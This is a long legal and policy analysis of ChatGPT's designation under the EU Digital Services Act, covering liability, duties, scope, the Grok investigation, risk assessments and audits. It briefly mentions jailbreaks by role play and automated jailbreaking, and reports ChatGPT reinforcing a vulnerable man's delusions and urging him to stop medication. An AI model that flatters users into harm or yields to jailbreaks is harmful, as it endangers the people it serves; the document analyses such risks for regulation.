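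If someone uploaded a pirated book to a public GPT, OpenAI could invoke Article 6 for the stored file, at least until it learned of the problem. But if the model invented a criminal record for a local politician, OpenAI would have to persuade a court that the user "provided" the false statement by asking a question. OpenAI's lawyers might have cited the Commission's decision if it had classed ChatGPT as a platform, but the court would still have had to decide who provided the statement.

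The search engine label leaves the liability question open too. Under Recital 28, OpenAI can claim an exemption if ChatGPT search qualifies as a conduit, caching or hosting service, but it would struggle to show that it is any of these. Article 4 protects a conduit only if it does not select or modify the information it transmits, and Article 5 does not protect a caching service that modifies information. ChatGPT selects material from web pages and rewrites it. To qualify for the hosting exemption in Article 6, OpenAI would have to show that it was storing the information at a user's request, and the owner of a website that appears in a search has normally made no such request.

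OpenAI therefore has a similarly weak claim to the DSA's liability exemptions for text that its model writes, whether ChatGPT is classed as a search engine or a platform. Lacking an exemption would not in itself make the company liable for every false or harmful answer. Under Recital 17, the exemptions only establish when a provider cannot be held liable, and other laws, such as national rules on defamation, determine when it is.

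Bassini and Palumbo propose a "stick-and-carrot" approach in which generative AI providers accept the DSA's duties on risk and illegal content and receive a host's protection from liability in return. They argue that strict liability would be harsh for content produced by a black box, and that smaller European companies would benefit most from an exemption. They also concede that it is debatable whether AI-generated text counts as third-party content. Their proposal is easier to defend as a reform than as an interpretation of the current Article 6.

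### The duties that come with each label

Classing ChatGPT as a search engine rather than a platform affects OpenAI's duties more clearly than its liability. Articles 16 to 18 apply to hosts, including platforms. Articles 20 to 23 and 25 to 28 apply only to platforms, and becoming very large does not bring a search engine under them. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) is therefore wrong to present Articles 26 and 28, on advertising and minors, as rules that apply to ChatGPT once it is designated.

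If ChatGPT had been classed as a platform, OpenAI would have had the same top-tier duties as under the search engine label, plus those in eleven more articles. The most important of the eleven is probably Article 28, which requires platforms to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors.

Some of these duties may still apply to parts of ChatGPT. If the GPT catalogue is an online platform, Articles 20 to 28 apply to it now, however many users it has, because only very small companies are exempt. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right that every search engine is a host, Articles 16 to 18 apply to ChatGPT search, Google Search and Bing.

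In another piece of untidy drafting, Article 3 defines "advertisement" and "recommender system" by reference to online platforms, although the rules on advertising archives and recommender systems for the largest services also name search engines. A court would be unlikely to read the definitions literally, because those rules would then have no effect on search engines.

In the table, "no" means that the label does not bring the duty by itself.

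| Duty | Hosting service | Online platform | Online search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact points, rules on terms and conditions, transparency reports (Articles 11–15) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A way for anyone to report illegal content (Article 16) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons to users whose content or account the service restricts (Article 17) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Telling the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten life or safety (Article 18) | Yes | Yes | No |
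| Internal complaints system and out-of-court settlement (Articles 20–21) | No | Yes | No |
| Priority for notices from approved "trusted flaggers", suspension of repeat offenders (Articles 22–23) | No | Yes | No |
| Publication of user numbers every six months (Article 24(2)) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on deceptive or manipulative design (Article 25) | No | Yes | No |
| Labelling of advertisements, no targeting by profiling with sensitive data (Article 26) | No | Yes | No |
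| Explanation of how recommender systems work (Article 27) | No | Yes | No |
| Protection of minors, no advertising to them based on profiling (Article 28) | No | Yes | No |
| Summary of the terms and conditions, and translations into the official languages of the countries served (Article 14(5)–(6)) | No | If very large | If very large |
| Risk assessment and mitigation (Articles 34–35) | No | If very large | If very large |
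| Yearly independent audit (Article 37) | No | If very large | If very large |
| A recommender option that does not use profiling (Article 38) | No | If very large | If very large |
| Public archive of advertisements (Article 39) | No | If very large | If very large |
| Data access for regulators and researchers (Article 40) | No | If very large | If very large |

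## Which parts of ChatGPT and which other AI assistants are covered

The Commission designated "ChatGPT", but it based the decision on 159.1 million users, counting only those who used the search feature. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI's duties also apply when ChatGPT answers without searching the web. The DSA's top tier of rules already covers other assistants if they are built into designated services, as Grok is on X, but a standalone chatbot such as Claude would need its own designation.

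### The narrow reading

Eliza Gkritsi and Pieter Haeck of Politico reported that the designation was narrow and left ChatGPT's conversations largely uncovered, according to The Next Web. On this reading, the top-tier duties apply when ChatGPT retrieves information from the web, but not when a conversation relies only on the model.

OpenAI's way of counting users fits the narrow reading. If only search users count towards the threshold, the duties would seem to cover only search.

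Mast, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, supports part of this view. *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (Mast, 2026) describes chatbots as a kind of search engine to the extent that they search the web and use what they find there. But Mast also thinks that any review of ChatGPT's risks should look at how people in the EU use it, and much of that use has nothing to do with search.

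Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, fears that the narrow reading is correct. The Next Web reports her view that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine" and that the law's strongest obligations do not cover the risks of the chatbot itself. She gave the examples of users becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot and of design that manipulates people or keeps them hooked. She wants the Commission to explain what the current rules do about both.

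### The broad reading

The simplest argument for a broader scope is that the decision names ChatGPT. Hoeijmakers (2026) points out in *Europe Has Decided ChatGPT Is a Search Engine* that the Commission did not designate a separate product called ChatGPT Search. Marco Bassini makes the same observation in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, but considers it an open question whether the Commission will apply the DSA to the whole service or only to the features that work like a search engine.

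Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, although other designations have separated the functions of a service. They give the example of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social networking component but not its messaging service.

Snapchat has a single entry in the Commission's list, so a designation can name a whole app even when only part of it meets the legal definition. The name "ChatGPT" therefore doesn't show how far the duties extend. If Snapchat's private messages are outside the top tier, OpenAI could argue that chats without a search are outside it too.

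WhatsApp is a more recent precedent. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) also uses the term "hybrid service", and says that WhatsApp passed the threshold through Channels, a feature for broadcasting updates to a large audience. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA*, the Commission said that the DSA does not cover WhatsApp's private messaging. The Commission's press release on ChatGPT contains no such exclusion.

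This is only modest evidence that the Commission wanted to include the whole chatbot. For WhatsApp, the Commission could rely on Recital 14, which excludes private messaging between a limited number of people from the definition of an online platform. The DSA contains no comparable exclusion for conversations with a machine, so the Commission had none to repeat for ChatGPT.

Before the designation, Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA* identified the key question as whether search is an independent service or part of the chatbot as a whole. Probably the best argument for treating ChatGPT as one service is that people type everything into the same box, and the same model decides whether to search and writes the answer either way. In WhatsApp, by contrast, people can read Channels without sending messages, and the two are in different parts of the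 app.

### Chat as a "related system"

Vermeulen and Lemoine also think there is a case for including the chat function in OpenAI's risk assessment, even if the designated search engine is only part of ChatGPT. Article 34(1) requires OpenAI to assess the risks that stem from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", and the chat function could be one of those related systems.

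The DSA does not define the term. The language model would almost certainly qualify, because ChatGPT's search could not work without it. If the model tends to invent quotations, for example, OpenAI would have to consider this at least where it affects answers that use search.

It is less clear whether the chat function qualifies as a related system. OpenAI could argue that "related systems" means the software that makes a search engine work, for example by ranking pages or placing advertisements, and that a conversation about someone's marriage contributes nothing to search. But Article 34(1) mentions the related systems alongside the service, which suggests that their risks count separately. Chat and search also share a model, an interface and a conversation history, so it would be strange to call them unrelated.

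The Commission can now examine "any related system", so its reach extends in some way beyond the search feature. However, the European Commission's press release describes this power in a sentence that also applies to Reddit and Roblox and includes the words "where applicable", so it is unclear whether ChatGPT has any related systems, or whether chat is one of them.

Vermeulen and Lemoine add that Article 34 would be useful even if their argument about chat failed. A regulator studying how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources would still have to look at how OpenAI designed and trained the model. Some of the regulator's findings would apply equally to conversations without a search.

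Hoeijmakers notes that even on the broad reading, the designation does not automatically extend to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or to the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. It is less clear whether the designation covers ChatGPT's business plans. They include search, but companies use them as private working tools, under different contracts from those of ordinary users.

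### Three prompts

The top-tier duties apply to a service rather than to single answers, so the Commission would not have to classify each ChatGPT conversation as regulated or unregulated. The practical question is which kinds of conversation OpenAI must study for risks. The first two examples below build on a comparison in The Next Web's article.

If a user in Cork asks who is standing in the local election and ChatGPT searches the web for the candidates, both readings cover that search. They also cover errors the model introduces when writing the answer, such as leaving out a candidate listed on the page it found, because returning results is part of what a search engine does.

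The user then asks which candidate would suit someone who cares about rents and bus routes, and ChatGPT answers without searching. On the narrow reading, OpenAI could leave such conversations out of its risk assessment, even if the model recommended a candidate who had already withdrawn. On the broad reading, OpenAI would have to consider them, either because chat is part of the designated service or because it is a related system.

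Under the narrow reading, an answer based only on training would receive less scrutiny than one based on current web pages, even though it is more likely to be out of date. OpenAI could also shrink the regulated part of ChatGPT by making it search less often. Still, the DSA is a law about intermediaries, and a model giving its own voting advice is not obviously passing on anyone else's information, which supports the narrow reading.

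In the third example, a user spends an evening talking to ChatGPT about a divorce. Halfway through, the user asks for a nearby counselling service. ChatGPT looks one up, and the conversation continues for two hours. The narrow reading would cover the search for a counsellor but leave out most of the rest of the conversation.

That line would be hard to draw in practice. The model can base a search on what the person said earlier, and later replies can draw on the pages it found. OpenAI could treat the search as a single exchange, or include every later reply that relied on the results. Either way, it would not have to consider whether hours of conversation might make someone dependent on the chatbot, the sort of harm that worries Schaldemose.

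On the broad reading, the whole conversation would be relevant. OpenAI would have to consider, for instance, whether ChatGPT tends to discourage people from contacting the counsellor it has just found. This reading also fits better with the user count. The person in this example counts towards the threshold because of one search, and it would be strange to count them but disregard nearly everything they did on the service.

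The broad reading seems more likely to prevail for the risk assessment, mainly because search and chat are hard to separate. But the unpublished decision could still define the designated service narrowly. The Next Web expects the first formal request for information to show how broadly the Commission reads its decision. The Commission had listed no such request to OpenAI by 6 November.

### Assistants built into designated services

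When a company builds an assistant into a service already designated as a very large online platform or search engine, the assistant does not need a separate designation, but the company must include it in that service's risk assessment. Article 34 also requires an assessment before the company releases any feature likely to have a critical impact on the service's risks.

| Assistant | Where people use it | Position in the top tier |
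|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | Google Search | Part of a designated search engine |
| Copilot in Bing | Bing | Part of a designated search engine |
| Meta AI | Facebook and Instagram | Part of designated platforms |
| Meta AI | Private chats on WhatsApp | Unclear, because the Commission designated WhatsApp for Channels |
| Grok | X | Part of a designated platform or a related system; under investigation |
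| Gemini, Claude and Perplexity | Their own apps and websites | Not designated as of 6 November 2026 |

AI Overviews are the AI-generated summaries that Google shows above its search results. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, is already using the DSA's data access rules to investigate whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites. Those rules are for research into the systemic risks of designated services, so AlgorithmWatch is assuming that AI Overviews are part of Google Search or one of its related systems.

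The European Commission asked about built-in assistants long before it designated ChatGPT. Its list shows requests for information to Google Search and Bing on 14 March 2024, and another to Bing on 17 May. The March requests concerned the risks of generative AI, including false answers and the manipulation of voters. The May request concerned Copilot in Bing and Bing's image generator.

This approach can be awkward to apply to Meta AI. On Facebook or Instagram, Meta AI is a feature of a designated platform. In a private WhatsApp chat, it appears inside a messaging service that the Commission says is excluded from the DSA. But the reason for the exclusion may not apply, because someone who asks Meta AI a question is not exchanging messages with another person.

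An assistant's legal status can also depend on how people access it. People can use Copilot and Grok in separate apps as well as on Bing and X. Bing and X are designated services, but that does not automatically put the separate apps in the top tier.

### The Grok investigation

Grok's integration into X is the most important test so far of how the DSA applies to a built-in assistant. Since 2024, Grok has let people on X generate text and images and has given context to posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X used it to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

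On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the investigation will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of bringing Grok into its service, and whether X carried out a separate risk assessment before deploying Grok's features and sent that assessment to the Commission.

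The Commission extended an older investigation into X on the same day. Since December 2023, it had been examining how X manages the risks of its recommender systems, which select the posts people see. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reported that the extension includes X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok. Grok may therefore also affect people who have never typed a question to it.

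The investigation was still open on 3 December, according to Vergnolle. The Commission's list of 6 November showed no preliminary findings (formal statements of suspected breaches) on Grok. It also showed that the Commission accepted an action plan from X in July 2026, but this probably relates to the €120 million fine of December 2025. Temu's entry likewise shows an action plan a few months after a fine.

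Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. One report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a low risk. After studying the legal and technical links between Grok and X, Vergnolle concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it in either case.

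Vergnolle wants the Commission to use the case to define "related system", so that companies cannot leave integrated services out of their reports. Such a definition could help settle the argument about ChatGPT's chat function. But the Commission might not need one, because it describes the case as being about "Grok's functionalities" in the X service and could find a breach by treating Grok as a feature of X.

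Grok's images spread publicly on X, while most ChatGPT conversations are private. A decision against X could therefore confirm that companies must assess built-in AI features before release, but leave open what duties OpenAI has to users in private conversations.

### Standalone assistants

ChatGPT is the first standalone AI service that the Commission directly supervises under the DSA, according to Brandstätter and Tar (2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook*). It was still the only such service on the Commission's list in November. Mast expects the Commission to designate other chatbots with comparable search functions once they pass the threshold.

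The Commission's reasoning seems to apply to rivals such as Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Perplexity, which can all search the web and write an answer from what they find. Perplexity may fit the definition of an online search engine better than ChatGPT, because its main purpose is to answer questions from web sources.

If these assistants are search engines, some of the DSA's general duties, including the duty to publish user numbers, apply to them before any designation. A company that denied running a search engine might not publish these numbers, but the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) confirms that the Commission could still designate the service. The Commission would need evidence of 45 million users in the EU, and a large number of users worldwide would not be enough by itself.

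Google Search is already designated as a very large online search engine, so the Commission might try to treat the Gemini app as a system related to it. But the Commission has designated Google Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube separately, each with its own user figure, which suggests it would designate Gemini separately too. A separate designation would also avoid a dispute over what "related" means.

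*When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, goes further and advises that any service with retrieval, ranking or recommendation features and a substantial EU audience should treat designation as a matter of "when", not "if". The advice is sensible for a company that wants to prepare early, but it overstates the law. Many services with such features are not search engines or platforms, and many will never reach 45 million users.

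The firm also relies on Virkkunen's promise not to hesitate over further designations, but her statement does not mention other chatbots, and it accompanied a decision that took ten months. The Commission could probably move faster next time because it has already decided that a chatbot can be a search engine.

A decision under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates competition in digital markets, also suggests that chatbots with search functions can count as search engines. The DMA requires Google to share search data with rivals. Search Engine Journal reports that, under a Commission decision of July 2026, these chatbots can qualify for the data if they meet the DMA's definition of a search engine. That definition is almost the same as the DSA's, except that it does not require an "intermediary" service. A company that used it to obtain Google's data would find it harder to argue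 to the Commission that its chatbot was not a search engine under the DSA.

A chatbot that cannot search the web, such as an app that offers only an artificial companion, could have 45 million users and still not be a search engine. It might be a platform if it let users publish their own characters or conversations, but private chats alone would not make it one. On the broad reading, OpenAI would therefore have to assess the risk of emotional dependence in ChatGPT, while the maker of a companion app of the same size might not have to.

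## The systemic risk assessment OpenAI must produce

Article 34 of the DSA requires OpenAI to assess how ChatGPT could harm people across the EU, and Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks it finds. The law largely lets OpenAI decide how to measure each risk and what to do about it, but the Commission can then object that the work was not good enough.

According to the European Board for Digital Services (2026), the Commission first found a breach of the risk assessment rules on 28 May 2026. It concluded that Temu had not diligently assessed the risk of illegal products on its site or the resulting harm to consumers. A careless assessment can therefore break the law even if the company later addresses the risk.

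### When an assessment is due

OpenAI's first assessment is due around the turn of the year, and further assessments are due at least once a year after that. OpenAI must also carry out an extra ("ad hoc") assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks it has identified.

The DSA does not define "critical impact". A new colour scheme for ChatGPT would not qualify, but a public feed of users' conversations almost certainly would, because private answers could then spread widely. Replacing the model behind ChatGPT is harder to classify.

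OpenAI must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission or Coimisiún na Meán on request. Regulators can therefore see the tests and data behind the report, while the public version can leave out confidential information.

### What the assessment must cover

Article 34(1) lists four groups of systemic risk:

- (a) the spread of illegal content through the service
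- (b) negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, non-discrimination, consumer protection, and the freedom and pluralism of the media
- (c) negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- (d) negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being

For the last three groups, the law covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, so OpenAI must assess foreseeable harms even without proof that ChatGPT has swung an election or made someone ill. It must weigh the severity and likelihood of each harm. Even rare errors matter in a service this large. If one in a thousand of the 159.1 million monthly search users on which the designation was based received a wrong answer about how to vote, that would be about 159,000 people.

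Article 34(2) then lists factors that could make these risks better or worse. The legislators wrote the list with social networks in mind, but most of it carries over to a chatbot:

| Factor | What OpenAI could examine in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Recommender systems and other algorithms | How ChatGPT decides whether to search, which pages it uses and which it cites |
| Content moderation | Which requests ChatGPT refuses, and how easily people get round a refusal |
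| Terms and conditions, and their enforcement | Whether OpenAI acts against users who break its rules |
| Advertising systems | Which advertisements appear next to which conversations |
| Data practices | What ChatGPT remembers about a user, and how this changes later answers |
| Deliberate manipulation | Websites written to mislead the model, and automated misuse |
| Regional and linguistic differences | Whether answers about an Estonian election are less accurate than answers about a German one |

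### What counts as reducing a risk

Article 35 requires OpenAI's measures to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and to fit the particular risks it has found. OpenAI must also consider how the measures affect fundamental rights. For example, a chatbot that refused to discuss politics would make fewer mistakes about elections, but it would also deny people information they are entitled to.

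The article lists eleven kinds of measure. Several suit ChatGPT, such as changing the service's design, testing its algorithms, giving users more information on screen and clearly marking realistic fake images. Others, such as working with trusted flaggers, make more sense for a platform that hosts users' posts. The list is optional, so the Commission could not fault OpenAI merely for skipping an item. It would have to show that the measures OpenAI chose were inadequate.

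Article 36 gives the Commission more direct powers in a crisis, when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in a large part of the EU. If the Board recommends it, the Commission can order OpenAI to assess ChatGPT's contribution to the threat and take measures against it. The Commission can't act without that recommendation. The order can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more. OpenAI chooses the specific measures.

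### How Google and Bing have done it

OpenAI can model its assessment on those of the two existing very large search engines. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) covers Google Search and the company's four designated platforms for the year to June 2025. Google says it had no regulatory guidance when it developed its method, so it borrowed from other fields, such as human rights and business risk assessment.

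Google begins with 42 "risk statements", each describing a possible harm. It looks for possible causes of each harm and estimates the "inherent" risk (the risk if Google did nothing about it) from the harm's severity and probability. It then reviews its existing safeguards and estimates the "residual" risk that remains. Finally, it compiles the measures and reports the results.

The method is sensible, but the estimate of residual risk depends on Google's own judgment of how well its safeguards work. Google concluded that its measures address the highest inherent risks and are well tailored to its services.

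The report is more than 150 pages long and has about one page on the introduction of AI Overviews. In the summary of its findings, Google discusses generative AI mainly as an outside development that makes it easier for other people to produce scams, misleading information and child sexual abuse material. OpenAI could hardly take the same approach, because its own model writes ChatGPT's answers.

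Bing's 2025 report also contains some very general risk statements. The European Board for Digital Services quotes one saying that content or activities on Bing might harm the right to non-discrimination, for instance by reinforcing stereotypes. The statement would fit almost any website, and it does not distinguish between biased pages that Bing finds and biased answers that its Copilot assistant writes, which would need different remedies.

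Critics have found similar weaknesses across the industry. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, a study by two European civil society groups, examined how companies dealt with civic discourse and elections in their second round of reports. The groups saw little sign that companies had learned since the first round and feared that the system was becoming a compliance exercise. They want companies to examine how the design of their services creates risk, and to publish indicators that outsiders can use to check whether a measure works.

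Google's 2025 report belongs to the third round, but the company says it used the same method as before, with some refinements. Its auditor was not fully satisfied either. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report 2025* (2025) responds to recommendations on the company's compliance with Articles 34(1) and 34(2), and auditors make such recommendations only when their opinion is less than fully positive.

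The Board has not said what a good report would look like. Its annual report is supposed to identify best practices, but in July 2026 the Board declined for the second time to single any out, saying the system was still at an early stage. It also warned that companies may favour a measure because it is cheap rather than because it works. Even if OpenAI copied Google's format, it would have little assurance that the Commission would accept the result.

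### Illegal content

Like any search engine, ChatGPT can lead people to illegal material that already exists. It can also write new material, such as hate speech or instructions for fraud. Lorente and Gardhouse point out that it can adapt such instructions to what a user already knows. OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests for this material, but people can sometimes get round the refusals with "jailbreaks", for example by presenting the request as role play. Researchers have shown that software can automate jailbreaking.

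Article 34(1)(a) uses the word "dissemination", but Recital 80 extends this group of risks to the misuse of a service for criminal offences, which would include a fraudster using ChatGPT to write a thousand convincing emails. OpenAI might argue that an answer shown to one person is not dissemination, because ChatGPT has no followers or reposts to spread it further. This is a fair point about a single hateful paragraph that nobody else reads, but the same answer can reach many people if they each ask for it.

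Lorente and Gardhouse show that jailbreaks are possible, but they do not estimate how often ChatGPT produces illegal content in ordinary use. OpenAI is much better placed to find out. It could measure how often known jailbreaks succeed in each major EU language and repeat the test after every change to its safeguards.

For web results, OpenAI could adopt measures that existing search engines use. The Board reports that some of them push harmful pages down the rankings instead of removing large numbers of results, and let people ask for the removal of intimate images shared without consent. Ranking would need to be stricter in ChatGPT, which may use only a handful of pages for an answer. A bad source that is easy to miss in tenth place on Google could supply half of a ChatGPT answer.

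### Elections and the accuracy of news

ChatGPT could affect an election without anyone intending it to, by giving the wrong polling date or inventing a candidate's position. Someone could also publish false pages hoping the model will repeat them.

Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that works on elections, told the Board that several chatbots had given false or misleading information about candidates, parties, voting procedures and who could vote. None of them consistently sent users to official sources. The errors are more worrying because they came in response to basic questions rather than attempts to trick the model. However, the passage the Board quotes doesn't identify the chatbots or include their error rates.

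According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), the likelihood of chatbots repeating false information rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. These figures cover chatbots as a group, so they do not give an error rate for ChatGPT's answers about the news. They may also be out of date, since the latest is more than a year old and companies often replace their models. The increase does show that newer models and web access do not automatically solve the problem.

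For voting procedures, the remedy is fairly clear. ChatGPT could always search before answering, rely on the electoral authority's website and link to it prominently. Some search engines already prioritize official information when people search for election terms. OpenAI could then publish error rates by country and language, the kind of indicator Liberties and EPD are asking for.

Political opinion is more difficult because no official website has the right answer. The Board stresses that the risk to civic discourse is not a "catch-all category" for speech people find unpleasant, and that measures must respect the right to receive information on sensitive political topics. OpenAI would probably do better to test whether ChatGPT treats parties even-handedly than to have it avoid the subject.

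Lorente and Gardhouse also describe a slower effect. A search engine encourages people to compare several sources, while ChatGPT gives them one coherent answer, so users may lose the habit of checking. This is plausible, but it would be very hard to measure in a yearly assessment or to separate from other influences on how people follow politics.

### Media pluralism

If ChatGPT summarises a newspaper's article well enough, the reader has no reason to visit the newspaper, which then loses advertising income and possible subscribers. If enough newspapers close, people have fewer independent sources of news, and ChatGPT has fewer to draw on. This is a risk to media pluralism, which Article 34(1)(b) covers under fundamental rights. The Verfassungsblog article by Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi mistakenly places it under point (d).

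The evidence on traffic is stronger for Google than for ChatGPT. Lorente and Gardhouse cite research that Google users who see an AI summary are only about half as likely to click on a link as those who do not. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi report that publishers' traffic from Google has fallen by 33% worldwide. Digital Content Next's *DCN perspective on EC investigation into Google's AI Overviews* (2025) gives a median fall of only 10% in a year among its members, even though the group represents publishers and has an incentive to emphasise their losses. The gap suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the publishers and period studied.

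However, ChatGPT sent users to news sites 25 million times between January and May 2025, compared with 1 million a year earlier, according to figures from the analytics company Similarweb that Lorente and Gardhouse cite. ChatGPT also had far more users by then. It would be more useful to know how many people would have visited a news site if ChatGPT had not answered their question, which referral counts cannot show.

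AlgorithmWatch has requested data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stay on Google to read the AI Overview. It also joined media organisations and other groups in calling AI Overviews a "Traffic Killer" in a complaint to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's DSA regulator. Italy's DSA authority has referred another complaint about AI Overviews and media pluralism to the Commission, according to the online post *Google's AI Overview DSA Liability*. A referral means that the authority suspects a breach but has not established one.

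Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources and citations affects publishers' visibility. Visibility would be easier to study than lost traffic. OpenAI could count how many different outlets ChatGPT cites in each country and check whether small or local ones almost never appear. If so, it could draw on a wider range of sources and make the links more prominent.

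The DSA probably could not make OpenAI pay publishers. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, who favour strict rules, accept that compensation is a matter for the EU's Copyright Directive.

### The well-being of adults

The risks to adults' mental health come mostly from long or personal conversations. ChatGPT can confidently give wrong medical advice, and it can agree with someone whose beliefs are becoming detached from reality. Lorente and Gardhouse describe a case from a New York Times investigation in which ChatGPT reinforced a vulnerable man's delusions and encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication and use more ketamine. He later said the crisis had nearly killed him. Other users have reported similar experiences.

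These cases show that the harm can be very serious, but not how common it is. Lorente and Gardhouse also cite a 31% fall in visits to health information websites since June 2024. That suggests more people are relying on chatbots for health questions, though it does not show whether they are worse off, since some may be getting clearer answers than the websites would have given them.

Article 34(1)(d) covers negative consequences for well-being only if they are "serious", so OpenAI need not treat every discouraging reply as a systemic risk. Dangerous crises among a small share of users would still count as one, because the service is so large. It is less certain whether the duty covers conversations without a web search.

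If it does, the measures could be extensive. Marco Bassini writes in Il Sole 24 Ore that the Commission could require safeguards in the app itself, possibly including emergency mechanisms for people in immediate danger. Some search engines already direct people who search for suicide or self-harm to family, friends and professionals. This works for a single alarming query, but a delusion can build over weeks without any single message triggering a warning. OpenAI would need to test whole conversations, for example by simulating a user who becomes steadily more paranoid and checking whether the model starts to disagree.

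Reminders to take a break would be easier to add, but the Board warns that offering screen-time tools does not guarantee that they work. Children face some of the same risks and need separate safeguards.

### Whether the duty could delay new models in Europe

In May 2025, more than a year before the designation, *ChatGPT’s EU digital rulebook designation could slow innovation cycle, create precedent* (Bertuzzi, 2025) warned that designation might significantly affect how quickly OpenAI could update ChatGPT's models. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) expects the duty to assess risks before launch to weigh more heavily on AI companies than on traditional services, because AI models and features change often and there is little guidance.

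The worry is reasonable because OpenAI has to decide before each major release whether the impact could be "critical", without knowing where the Commission would draw the line. A cautious company might assess nearly every release, or launch in the United States first and in Europe later. The Grok investigation also suggests that the Commission takes the duty seriously.

However, Article 34 does not require OpenAI to wait for the Commission to approve its report, and the law sets no minimum period between the assessment and the launch. OpenAI could also reuse much of the safety testing it already does for new models, although it would have to add questions about matters such as European elections and publishers.

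Google's experience with AI Overviews is the closest precedent. *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA* (Ferrari, 2025) reported that Google submitted an ad hoc assessment before the EU launch. The Commission was still reviewing the feature's compliance in August 2025, months after it became available in some member states.

Google's AI Overviews reached Europe late. The European Parliamentary Research Service attributes the delay to regulatory reasons and says that by October 2025 the feature was available in every member state except France. But the DSA is the same in France as in the other 26 countries, so it cannot by itself explain why France did not have the feature. Google also had to consider competition, copyright and AI rules, so the delay does not show how much time the risk assessment added.

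Whether OpenAI must assess every new model depends partly on the word "functionalities" in Article 34. OpenAI could argue that a better model is not a new functionality if ChatGPT's features stay the same. That argument would be risky for a major upgrade, because a new model can change which sources ChatGPT relies on and how it responds to someone in distress. It is much stronger for small updates. Most likely, OpenAI will do some extra work before big releases and perhaps delay them briefly, and routine updates will go ahead as usual.

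### What compliance might cost

Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi cite two estimates of what compliance costs a large platform. The research centre of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates $150 million, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, estimates €260 million a year.

The CCIA represents technology companies that have to pay these costs, so it benefits if the rules look expensive. The Bertelsmann Stiftung is a major shareholder in the media group Bertelsmann, whose publishing businesses could gain from tighter rules on AI companies. The foundation has less obvious reason to exaggerate the burden, yet its estimate is higher. But the two figures may not measure the same thing, and only the second is explicitly annual.

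Neither is a forecast for ChatGPT. As a search engine, it avoids some of the costs of a large social network, such as running a complaints system for users' posts. But testing a model that can discuss almost anything, in all the EU's languages, could be expensive.

Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi also worry that high compliance costs could protect the largest companies from competition. They cite a study of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which found that profits fell by 12.1% at small IT firms and 4.6% at large ones. But they acknowledge the comparison is imperfect, because the GDPR applies to companies of every size. A new rival to ChatGPT would not face the DSA's top-tier costs until it reached the user threshold.

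## Audits, public reports and researchers' access to data

OpenAI writes ChatGPT's risk assessment itself, but the DSA provides for checks by an outside auditor, compliance officers inside the company, readers of OpenAI's published reports and researchers who obtain its data. Under Article 40, the Commission and Coimisiún na Meán can also demand data and make OpenAI explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. The most important documents probably won't be public until early 2028.

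### The yearly audit

Under Article 37, OpenAI must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers all the duties in Chapter III of the DSA that apply to the service, including the risk assessment, contact points for users and the advertising archive. It also covers any commitments OpenAI has made under the DSA's voluntary codes of conduct.

The auditor's overall opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific changes and a timetable, and OpenAI has one month to respond with an "audit implementation report". OpenAI may reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe anything it has done instead.

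*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules for audits. Auditors need a high but not absolute level of confidence in their conclusions, and OpenAI must give them access to its documents, staff, premises and test systems. For chat functions based on large language models, which the regulation mentions briefly, auditors should first examine the company's own controls and then choose tests accordingly. The tests can be adversarial, so an auditor could try its own jailbreaks on ChatGPT instead of relying on OpenAI's figures.

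The weak point of the audits is their criteria, which start from the benchmarks that the company uses to monitor itself. Suppose OpenAI decided that ChatGPT was safe enough if it refused 90% of requests for help with fraud, and the auditor measured 92%. If the auditor considered OpenAI compliant by that benchmark but thought the 90% target too lenient, it could say so, but its conclusion would still be "positive with comments".

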